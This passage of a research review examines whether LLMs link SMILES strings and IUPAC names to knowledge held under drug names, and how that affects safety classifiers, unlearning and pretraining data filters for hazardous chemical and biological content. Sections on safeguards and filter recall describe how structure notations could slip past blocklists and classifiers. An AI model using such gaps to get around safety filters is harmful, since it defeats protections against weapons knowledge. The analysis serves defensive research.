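3. The model reads the SMILES sentence again. This time the researchers overwrite the activations at the last token, after the same layer, with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. The researchers record the probability of the correct ending again, and repeat the procedure at other layers.

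The measure of success is the share of the original gap that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{SMILES}}}{\ell_{\text{name}} - \ell_{\text{SMILES}}}.$$

Each ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct ending. If ℓ were −1 with the name, −3 with SMILES and −1.5 after the patch, the patch would have closed 1.5 units of the 2-unit gap, so *R* would be 75%. Saadi and Wang included only drugs for which the name gave a clear advantage, which left 491 of the 896 for Qwen2-72B.

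At the best layer, the patch closed between 76% and 138% of the gap, depending on the model. Values above 100% mean that the correct ending was more probable in the patched run than in the run with the name. The best layer was between halfway and about five-sixths of the way through the network. As a control, Saadi and Wang patched in activations from a drug with a different use. This made the correct ending less probable in every model, so the benefit depends on which drug the activations come from.

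The result shows that the later layers can produce the right answer when given the right activations, and that the SMILES string fails to produce those activations. But by the middle of the network, the saved activations at the last token may already encode the answer itself (such as "pain") rather than the identity of the drug. In that case, the patch would supply the answer to the SMILES run without linking the string to the drug. The control is also consistent with this explanation, since activations from a different drug would supply a different answer.

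Comparing activations gives more direct evidence that the link is weak. Saadi and Wang averaged each model's activations over a prompt containing one identifier, then looked for the closest match among the 896 prompts containing SMILES strings. For trivial names, the closest match was the right drug at most 2.8% of the time, even at the best layer. For IUPAC names, the two ChemDFM models reached 13.5% and 15.0%. Chance is 0.11%. Chemistry training seems to have linked IUPAC names and SMILES strings to each other much more than it linked either to trivial names. Tokenization may affect this measurement, because the average covers every token in the prompt and a long SMILES string contributes many more tokens than a short name.

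Saadi and Wang also developed a training method that restored much of the missing access from SMILES, one molecule at a time.

### Translating between notations

A model that could reliably translate a SMILES string into a familiar name could use what it knows about the compound under that name. Translation ability therefore matters, and scores vary enormously with the compounds and the direction of translation.

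*ChemInsight* includes 50 single-step questions on basic skills, 30 of which cover converting common names into IUPAC names or SMILES. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were 44.5% to 78.8% accurate on IUPAC names and 29.4% to 56.6% accurate on SMILES, though these ranges come from few compounds. Most of the models did better at predicting a compound's properties.

*Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) reports a larger test on 9,201 molecules that the models were unlikely to have memorised, because chemists added them to PubChem after GPT-5's release. The paper also introduces MolJSON, a notation that lists every atom with a label and then every bond as a pair of labels. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy at low reasoning effort and without tools.

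| Starting notation | To SMILES | To IUPAC name | To MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | – | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| IUPAC name | 43.7% | – | 71.0% |
| MolJSON | 48.3% | 50.3% | – |

GPT-5 could read most SMILES strings, converting 92.3% of them into correct lists of atoms and bonds, but it had much more trouble writing SMILES strings and IUPAC names. When asked to count the bonds between two atoms, which requires reading a structure but not writing one, GPT-5 was right 92.2% of the time from SMILES and 82.7% from IUPAC names. Its errors with IUPAC names were concentrated in molecules whose rings share atoms. Georgia Tech reports a similar gap between reading and writing on another benchmark, MolLangBench, where GPT-5 scored 86.2% on recognising features of molecules and 43% on generating molecules.

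These abilities are recent. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, failed to name any of 100 drug-like molecules from their SMILES strings. OpenAI's o3-mini named 10%, 18% and 29% at its three levels of reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named up to 44%. The test accepted any name that standard software could convert back into the right molecule. GPT-5 later made one mistake on the benchmark's 108 questions about the distance between two atoms, according to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*.

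Small models can also translate well after specialised training. A four-billion-parameter model in *BioMatrix* (2026) converted 92.8% of IUPAC names into the right SMILES string, but only 55.2% of SMILES strings into the expected IUPAC name. The second score may be lower partly because a molecule can have several valid IUPAC names and the test required an exact match.

But training on translation doesn't always teach a general skill. Deng and Morris (2026), in *MolReps*, trained another model of about that size on thousands of conversions between notations, all involving the same 200 molecules. Its accuracy on new conversions of those molecules rose from 4% to 75%. On 20 molecules that were absent from the training data, it went from 3.9% to 3.1%. The model learned to write valid strings for unfamiliar molecules more often, but they nearly always represented the wrong molecule. With so few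 molecules to learn from, it had apparently memorised which strings belong together.

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), an older test, found the opposite of the usual pattern. It used 100 chemicals from a guidebook for emergency responders. Six models averaged 91.7% when translating between structural notations such as SMILES and IUPAC names, but 60.5% when translating to or from common names or other everyday identifiers. GPT-4o, which named none of the drug-like molecules, scored 92.4% on the structural translations. The choice of compounds probably explains much of the difference. Chemicals in an emergency guidebook tend to be simple and well documented, so their names and SMILES strings may appear side by side many times in a model's training data. Some of the questions also give only a molecular formula and require one particular structure. Several compounds can share a formula,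 so a correct answer must come partly from memory.

Newer models may well do better than these scores suggest. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* describes a test on 20 compounds that chemists published after the models' training data ended. One task was to work out a compound's structure from its NMR spectrum, a measurement that reveals how its atoms are arranged. Anthropic reports that, for the more complex structures, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on most or all attempts when also given the SMILES string of the starting material. The task would be hard without a good grasp of SMILES, though it doesn't test translation between names.

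### What follows for safeguards

Saadi and Wang's results suggest that a filter and the model it protects could share a weakness. A classifier built on a language model may fail to connect a compound's SMILES string with what it has learned about the compound by name. If the protected model has the same problem, it will often be unable to give a useful answer to the request that the classifier misjudged. This is an inference, because Saadi and Wang used questions about medicines and did not test classifiers or hazardous knowledge.

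Even if the inference is right, relying on this protection would be unwise. It applies only to facts that a model associates with a compound's name. Models answered questions about structure better when given SMILES, so the notation gives no protection there. The protection also requires the guarded model to read SMILES about as badly as the classifier does. Developers often use a small model as the classifier because it has to check every exchange, and a large guarded model may be much better at chemistry.

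The protection should also shrink as models get better at translating, though better translation may not be enough. Most translation tests ask for an IUPAC name, but in ChemIDBench, models recalled a drug's use nearly as poorly from its IUPAC name as from SMILES. To benefit, a model must translate the structure into the everyday name. Even then, ChemDFM-v2.0 usually failed to recall the use of drugs it could name.

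Reasoning may remove that last obstacle. Saadi and Wang told the models not to explain their answers and limited them to 40 tokens, so the models had little chance to write down a name and then use it. A reasoning model can write "aspirin" in its reasoning, which puts it in much the same position as the models that received the name in the prompt, and those recovered nearly all of the missing knowledge. None of the seven models was a reasoning model, so it is still unknown how much of the binding failure survives in current systems.

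Developers can also translate chemical identifiers without the language model. *NISPO* (2026) is an open-source program that generates IUPAC names from structures, and an older program called OPSIN converts IUPAC names into structures. A developer could use such software to convert the identifiers in a document or request into one standard form before passing them to a classifier. A database lookup could then add the everyday name, the step that helped most in Saadi and Wang's experiments. The lookup would work only for compounds in the database, and the software would first have to find the chemical strings in the surrounding text.

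The main concern for unlearning is that a developer may remove a fact under one identifier but leave it reachable under another. Saadi and Wang's experiment is relevant because facts edited under trivial names mostly failed to carry over to SMILES.

### How much of the gap is due to tokenization

ChemIDBench can't separate tokenization from rarity and chemical reasoning, but some of the results count against the simplest version of each explanation.

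All seven models in ChemIDBench detected benzene rings better from a drug's SMILES string than from its trivial name, even though the SMILES string usually takes many more tokens, so a high token count is not a handicap in itself. How a string splits into tokens could still affect how well models recall facts. Six of the seven models recalled a drug's use more often from its IUPAC name than from SMILES, perhaps because IUPAC names contain familiar pieces such as "benzoic", while the pieces of a SMILES string mean little on their own.

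Difficulty with chemical structure can't be the whole explanation either. Saadi and Wang repeated their experiment with human proteins, using the symbol of the gene that encodes the protein or an accession number, a catalogue entry such as P04637 that contains no structure to work out. The five models essentially never identified the gene from the accession number. When asked where in the cell the protein is found, they were right at most 23.9% of the time, which is worse than always giving the most common location. Adding the gene symbol restored nearly all of the missing knowledge in the four models that knew the symbols well. Rarity could explain this result, because accession numbers seldom appear in ordinary prose. Tokenization could too, because it splits a code of letters and digits into pieces that mean nothing separately.

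The evidence that models handle rare notations worse is also mixed. GPT-5 wrote MolJSON more accurately than SMILES, although Runcie and colleagues had only just invented MolJSON and the model had no training in it. But GPT-5-mini produced the right SELFIES string in only 13 of 2,100 attempts and returned nothing in about half of them. Runcie and colleagues suspect that SELFIES is too uncommon in public data for the model to have learned it. Tokenizers split SELFIES very consistently, so consistent splitting was not enough for the model to write it accurately. All these results concern writing structures, and rarity may matter more for recalling facts.

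Rewriting a SMILES string comes closer to a test of tokenization, because the notation and the molecule stay the same while many of the tokens change. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* found that rewriting the strings made little difference to how often o3-mini produced a correct IUPAC name, but lowered its scores by about 40% on questions about the distance between two atoms. If unfamiliar splits were a general handicap, scores should have fallen on both tasks. The paper points instead to a shortcut in the standard strings, where one of the two atoms always came first, so the position of the other was a good guide to the distance. Rewriting also changes the order of the atoms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

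Further training on chemistry can improve recognition. Llama-3-8B named 0.6% of the drugs from SMILES, and its chemistry-trained counterpart, ChemDFM-v1.5, named 8.0%. The figures were 0.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 6.9% for ChemDFM-v2.0. Such training normally keeps the original tokenizer, so the improvement most likely comes from the additional chemistry data. Most of the drugs remained unrecognised, and tokenization could be part of the reason.

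A better test could use only trivial names, since some drug names are a single token and others split into several. A researcher could compare drugs whose names occur about equally often in a public training corpus but fall just on either side of the tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff, as Lesci and colleagues did for ordinary text. If splitting makes facts harder to recall, models should answer questions about the drugs with split names less accurately.

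## Filtering training documents with word lists and classifiers

A document filter removes texts from a model's training data before training starts. This task is easier than the recall questions in ChemIDBench. The filter doesn't need to recall what a compound does, because the document usually describes it in other words. A paper on aspirin, for example, will mention pain and inflammation whatever name or notation it uses for the drug. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) gives one of the few detailed published accounts of such a filter. The filter targeted biological content, so the results are more relevant to names in general than to chemical notation.

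### Building the word list

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist in three steps from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, which experts had selected for containing proxy knowledge. They kept another 2,444 papers from the set for the final test.

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, read each paper and listed its specialist terms, such as the names of organisms, compounds, diseases and methods. Its instructions excluded common English words and terms that the COVID-19 pandemic had made familiar.
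2. The same model looked at each term in isolation and kept those relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers dropped terms that are too common in general biology. For every term that remained, papers with proxy knowledge accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences.

This left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 in the paper's appendix includes ordinary laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", along with organisms, a few compounds and what looks like a database accession number. The sample contains no SMILES strings, as one would expect of a list drawn from the prose of biology papers.

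The filter then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go into the training set. The "strong" version of the filter removes documents with two or more, while the "weak" version can pass them to a classifier for further review. Of about 410 million web documents, 91.6% needed no further review. O'Brien and colleagues describe this stage as plain string lookups, which ordinary processors can run efficiently and in parallel.

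The lookup compares characters, so its result depends on how the document spells the name. "β-carotene" and "beta-carotene" are different strings, and "aspirin" has almost no text in common with "acetylsalicylic acid". A variant gets onto the list only if one of the source papers used it and it passed the later checks. Rare names are therefore a problem for blocklists too, but here "rare" means rare in the source papers.

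### Why one missed spelling rarely matters

The filter flags a document that contains any two of the 6,178 terms, so it doesn't depend on a particular name. For example, if a similar list were made to catch papers about painkillers, a paper that identified aspirin only by its SMILES string would still match "analgesic" and "cyclooxygenase" (the enzyme that aspirin blocks).

The effect is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. Let a document mention *n* things that the list covers, and let each have an independent probability *p* of appearing in a form that the list lacks. The document escapes if at most one of them matches:

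$$P(\text{escape}) = p^n + n(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}.$$

With *p* = 0.3, a document with two such terms escapes the filter 51% of the time. The rate falls to 22% with three terms and to about 0.014%, or one document in 7,000, with ten.

A long list and the repetitiveness of technical writing help the filter avoid missing documents. A rule that required only one match would miss even fewer (9% of those with two terms, in this example). Requiring two matches reduces false alarms, and a long list keeps misses acceptably low.

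Assuming that the filter misses each term independently also overstates how well it works. The filter tends to miss terms together, as when a document is in another language or is a data table that lists every compound as a structure string. Such a table has little surrounding prose that could identify it. Short texts are also easy to miss, since they may contain only two or three listed terms.

### Recall and precision in 1,000 documents

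Recall is the share of relevant documents that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. O'Brien and colleagues measured both for the blocklist on two test sets. On the first, which contained scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, recall was 98.0% and precision was 58.3%. On the second, which added web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%.

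Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all documents that are relevant. If *r* is the recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

The table applies the figures to 1,000 documents. Its last column is an estimate for the web text that made up most of the training data.

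| Per 1,000 documents | Papers and rewrites | With labelled web pages added | Web text in training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents (base rate) | 432 | 356 | about 10 |
| Relevant and flagged | 423 | 350 | about 10 |
| Relevant and missed | 9 | 6 | unknown |
| Harmless but flagged | 303 | 445 | about 75 |
| Precision | 58% | 44% | about 11% |

In the paper, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of the web documents, and Llama 3.3 labeled about 11% of a sample of some 75,000 flagged pages as relevant. This implies that just under 1% of the web documents were relevant, if Llama's labels are right and the blocklist missed few relevant documents. The filter flags a much smaller share of harmless web pages (about 7.5%) than of harmless test documents (53%), because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. Even so, roughly nine out of ten flagged pages would be false alarms.

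The second test set adds no information about what the blocklist misses. O'Brien and colleagues took its web pages from those the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch all the relevant ones. Consistent with this, both recall figures correspond to about 194 missed documents. Precision dropped for the same reason, since every harmless web page in the set was one the list had wrongly flagged.

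The remaining result, 98% on the first set, is narrower than it looks. About three quarters of the relevant documents in that set were rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B had turned each of the 2,444 papers into a lecture, an exam and an article, to check that the filter could handle other genres. But it was instructed to keep all technical terminology in the lectures and articles. The test therefore varied the style of the documents much more than the names, which came from the same collection of papers as the list.

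*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a later blocklist with a similar limitation, though this one is for removing text about AI systems in conflict with humans. Its designers chose the terms by hand, aiming to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because they used those examples to choose the terms, perfect recall on them is weak evidence of high recall on new documents.

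### A classifier with its own tokenizer

The second stage of the filter is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained to label documents as relevant or harmless. Its 198,184 training examples were the papers, their rewrites and the web pages that Llama had labelled. The harmless examples included texts on chemistry, physics and law, so the classifier learned to let ordinary chemistry through. It was not trained to find hazardous chemistry, so it should not be expected to do so.

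ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at once. The filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set this threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final stage of training, this setting removed 5.0% of the documents, compared with 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

Tokenization affects how much text fits into a chunk, as well as whether the classifier recognises a name. Each chunk holds a fixed number of tokens, and chemical strings use more tokens than prose of the same length, so a passage full of them fills more chunks. If one suspicious chunk is enough to remove a document, splitting the document into more chunks makes its removal more likely.

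The effect would be different in a filter that averages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) built a classifier for medical text that turns each chunk into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and scores the result. A passage that splits into many tokens gets more weight in the average, and a brief medical passage in a long document can have little effect on the score. Neither group measured how much this matters in practice.

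The order of the stages limits what a classifier can contribute. It reads only the documents that the blocklist has flagged, so it can rescue harmless ones but can't find those that the list missed. The recall of the whole pipeline is the product

$$R = r_{\text{list}} \times r_{\text{classifier}},$$

where the second factor is the classifier's recall on flagged documents. If the list caught 98% and the classifier then correctly kept hold of 95% of those, the pipeline would catch 93%. A name that the classifier misreads can only make things worse than the blocklist alone.

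In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier and the trained models have closely related tokenizers. The trained models use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. The classifier is based on ModernBERT, which uses a modified version of the tokenizer from OLMo, another open model (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the original OLMo tokenizer as GPT-NeoX's with a few special tokens added. The filter and the models probably split most names the same way, so the experiment can't show what a larger mismatch would do. Larger mismatches must be common, because when ModernBERT was introduced, most recent classifiers of its type still used the tokenizer of BERT, a much older model.

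A mismatch between the filter's tokenizer and the model's does no harm by itself, because the filter only decides whether to keep or remove each document, and the larger model reads what remains with its own tokenizer. But a developer can't infer which strings the filter will miss from those the model handles poorly, or fix the filter by giving the model a better tokenizer. A string that the small classifier fails to recognize can stay in the training text, and a much larger model may learn from it.

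A filter may also remove harmless text because it is unfamiliar. O'Brien and colleagues found that the two-stage filter had mistakenly removed an exercise in translating United Nations documents into French. They suspect that translation tasks cause many false alarms because the classifier had been trained only on English. At such a low threshold, an unfamiliar string could also push a document towards removal. No one has published results showing whether chemical notation raises or lowers the score.

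### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The final stage, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter used only the blocklist throughout training. The weak filter used only the blocklist for the first 500 billion tokens, then added the classifier in the final stage.

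| Filter | WMDP biology, all questions | Harder to guess | Without options shown | General knowledge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added) | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Chance is 25% on all the WMDP columns. The answers to the original questions can often be guessed from the options, and always picking the longest one scores 46%. For the "harder to guess" column, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In the next column, the model scores the text of each option without seeing the others, and the most probable option, after an adjustment for length, counts as its answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test.

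Scoring the answer text makes the measurement depend on tokenization again, because a long name split into many tokens can score differently from a short one. This doesn't distort the comparison between the models, because they all share a tokenizer.

The strong filter, which used no tokenizer, removed about as much knowledge as any other version. Running the classifier in both stages gave similar scores (35.3% and 25.7% on the last two WMDP columns). How well ModernBERT processed the names therefore had very little effect on the outcome. The classifier mainly benefited general knowledge, because it returned harmless scientific documents to the training set. The whole two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation required.

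The knowledge was also hard to put back. After further training on WMDP's forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored low on proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance that safeguards added after training can provide. They also tested circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

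Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. In another test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. This is expected, since a model can use a fact in its prompt without having seen it in training. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training combined with relevant text in the prompt.

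### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering on a wider target, harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of finding this text. It scored most of them by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Method | How it scores a document | F1 |
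|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written set of rules | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model applies what it learned from labelled examples | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in CBRN text and an ordinary model both predict the document, and a large advantage for the specialist suggests harm | Lower |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier weighs pairs of neighbouring words | Lower |
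| Named-entity match | A string search measures the density of listed names | Not scored |

The named-entity match is a blocklist that measures how densely the listed names occur, while two terms anywhere in the document are enough to trigger O'Brien and colleagues' list. Density depends more on which name an author uses. If a list contains "aspirin" and an author writes "acetylsalicylic acid" half the time, the measured density falls by half, but a rule based on two matches might be unaffected.

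Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering science questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. High F1 scores on these documents did not reliably predict how well a classifier would filter real text. When they combined the top-scoring prompted classifier with the fine-tuned one in a two-step filter, it slightly raised CBRN knowledge instead of reducing it. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Text that a chatbot writes in answer to a question is also likely to favour familiar names, so the F1 scores are probably weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle rarer identifiers.

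They chose the fine-tuned classifier on its own. It lowered the trained model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction. The calculation counts only accuracy above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter gave a 46% reduction on the full set of biology questions. The absolute change in Anthropic's experiment was only 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model already scored poorly. At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in useful abilities, which they tested on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the harmless chemistry and biology that an overly broad filter would be most likely to damage. The results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds.

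Chen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added a string search for named entities to a fine-tuned classifier that reads tokens, so that either could flag a document. They think the classifier was already catching most of the documents containing the listed names. This is mild evidence against a serious tokenization problem for those names, since a classifier that often failed to recognise them should have gained from a search that doesn't depend on tokenization. The result doesn't show how well the classifier handles identifiers missing from the list, which both methods could overlook.

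### How long the effect lasts

More recent experiments suggest that filtering delays relearning less than the *Deep Ignorance* results imply. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of further training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Periodically interrupting the original training to push the model away from medical text raised that figure to about two million.

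The contrast with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens partly reflects what each study measured. Predicting medical prose depends on style and common vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, whereas answering WMDP questions requires particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught about 99% of medical documents at a precision of 0.45, very close to the blocklist's figures, so the filter itself was not obviously worse.

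*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation for why withheld abilities return so fast. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal trained a small model on SMILES strings but gave it no training signal for the digits that close rings. Where a ring should have closed, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 0.36. The model had evidently learned most of what it needed from the rest of the notation.

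In chess, web text and SMILES, models needed less data to recover a missing skill as they improved. Most of these experiments withheld the training signal for individual tokens, but removing whole chess games had a similar, slightly weaker effect. A filter for hazardous chemistry would leave ordinary chemistry in place, including many harmless SMILES strings. If the pattern holds, a capable model would need few additional documents to extend its general chemistry skill to the compounds that the filter removed. For models trained on proteins, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) likewise found filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

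### Recall by type of identifier

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report separate recall figures for documents that use trivial names, systematic names or structure strings. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's accuracy on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue instead that near-chance WMDP scores show that recall was high enough.

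That argument is reasonable for knowledge in the form WMDP tests, mostly English prose with familiar names, but weaker for knowledge attached to other identifiers. In ChemIDBench, models could rarely retrieve through one identifier what they knew through another. If a fact stayed in the training text only beside a SMILES string, the WMDP score might therefore be the same as if the filter had removed it.

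Commercial developers disclose even less. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune (2025), the company reused filters from GPT-4o to screen its open-weight model's training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several developers and found none that explained precisely what the company had filtered, how it had done so, or how well it had worked.

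A small experiment could supply the missing measurement. A researcher could take a few thousand documents about painkillers, make copies that differ only in whether they write "aspirin", its IUPAC name or its SMILES string, and run them all through a blocklist and a classifier trained to detect that subject. Any change in the blocklist's recall would have to come from the characters. For the classifier, the researcher could train two versions on the same labelled documents with different tokenizers. If one version missed SMILES copies much more often than the other, the way the strings were split would be the likely cause. The documents should include some with very little prose, because *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and similar work on removing single tokens deal with the case in which a filter can't rely on the rest of the page.

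## Filtering or marking training text token by token

A document filter keeps or removes whole pages, although many pages mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that only about 23% of the web documents they used had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards much harmless text and leaves medical passages in the pages it keeps. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

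Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in the training text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but normal at everything else, including biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, pharmaceuticals and virology, and excludes non-medical biochemistry and genetics.

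### Labelling the tokens

To get token-level labels, Rathi and Radford applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. This autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the activations as about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at any one token.

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
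2. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their average activation.
3. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one of the 600 features is active there at all. This step repeats until the labels stop changing.

The last step extends the label from key words to whole phrases, so that every word of "insert the catheter" is labeled medical. This should also help with names that the tokenizer splits into pieces, because a label on one piece can spread to the others.

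Running a nine-billion-parameter model over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels only to train a small classifier. Its tokenizer differed from Gemma's, so their tokens did not always line up. Where a medical Gemma token covered only part of a new token, they labelled the whole new token as medical. This rule errs toward removing too much text at the edges of a name.

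The classifier consists of two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. At token *i*, a linear probe combines their activations into a probability:

$$P(\text{medical at } i) = \sigma\!\left(w^{T}[\overrightarrow{h}_i\,;\,\overleftarrow{h}_i] + b\right).$$

The two *h* terms are the activations of the two models, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

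### A drug name in pieces

In *An Information Extraction Study* (2023), two BERT-type tokenizers split words in drug names into about four pieces on average. A tokenizer might split the antibiotic ampicillin into "amp", "ic" and "illin". On its own, "amp" could be a unit of electric current, and "ic" ends thousands of English words. Only the surrounding tokens show that both belong to a drug name. A model reading left to right hasn't reached "illin" when it processes "amp", whereas a model reading right to left has. Context from both sides should therefore help most at the start of a name.

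Some drug-name endings carry meaning by themselves. The World Health Organization standardises many of them, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that language models often described them as real antibiotics. In a multiple-choice test on 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 and on the whole name for 157. A classifier could probably learn to label "cillin" with little help from context, but only if the tokenizer keeps the ending as one token, because it would have to learn a different piece such as "illin" separately.

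The final classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model used in O'Brien and colleagues' document classifier. All the candidates use the text on both sides of a token, so the scores don't show how much the right-hand context contributes. Rathi and Radford also give no separate error rate for pieces of words, and a classifier could score well overall while failing on them. If drug names made up 5% of medical tokens, a classifier that missed every one would lose only five percentage points of recall.

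Software for finding chemical names in text treats fragments more explicitly. *OpticalBERT and OpticalTable-SQA* describes a scheme in which the first piece of a name gets one label, later pieces get another, and all other tokens get a third. An older study, *ChemTok*, comes close to isolating the tokenizer's effect on this task. It compared a tokenizer that has special rules for chemistry against the tokenizers of two leading systems, using the same two learning algorithms. The chemistry tokenizer split fewer names wrongly and led to better recognition on both datasets. Tokenization can thus affect how well software labels chemical names, although these tokenizers used hand-written rules rather than learned merges.

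### Masking the loss or hiding the token

A language model learns by predicting each token from those before it. Its loss is the sum of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss masking drops the terms for the tokens to be forgotten:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here *x*ᵢ is token *i*, *x*₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, θ is the model's parameters, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for a medical token and 0 otherwise. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) had already used a loss of this form on toxic text.

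The table applies it to "She took ampicillin daily", with invented probabilities and with only the drug name labelled as medical.

| Token | *m* | Probability | −log *p* | Counted after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| took | 0 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| amp | 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 |
| ic | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| illin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| daily | 0 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

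The full loss is 17.7 and the masked loss is 10.1. Under the masked loss, the model isn't trained to produce the name, but the name is still in its context when it predicts "daily", and training on that prediction can shape how it represents the drug.

Wang and colleagues wanted this side effect, and their models became better at recognising toxic text without producing more of it. In a second experiment, models learned to answer questions about fictitious entities while avoiding the entities' names. This is a problem for hazard filters because masking a compound's name does not stop a model from learning facts about the compound. The facts need masking too, which is why labels that cover whole phrases matter.

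Rathi and Radford also tested a stricter method, which they call removal. It masks the loss and replaces every medical token in the input with the same special "hidden" token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hide}} = -\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i}),$$

where *x̃* is the text after the replacement. The model now predicts "daily" from "She took" and three hidden tokens. It can't learn anything about ampicillin from the sentence, but the sentence is less coherent.

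The two methods also respond differently when the classifier misses part of a name. If it misses only "illin", masking leaves "amp" and "ic" visible in the context, so the model learns to complete the name. Removal hides those two tokens, and the model learns much less. Most of the name's loss falls on "amp", because the rest is easy to predict once the name has begun. If the classifier missed "amp" instead, the model would learn that this drug fits this context, whereas it would mostly learn spelling from "illin".

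Such partial misses could be common. If a classifier missed each piece of a four-piece name independently 10% of the time, it would miss at least one piece in 34% of such names. Real errors are probably correlated, since neighbouring pieces share most of their context.

### What token filtering achieved

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally well:

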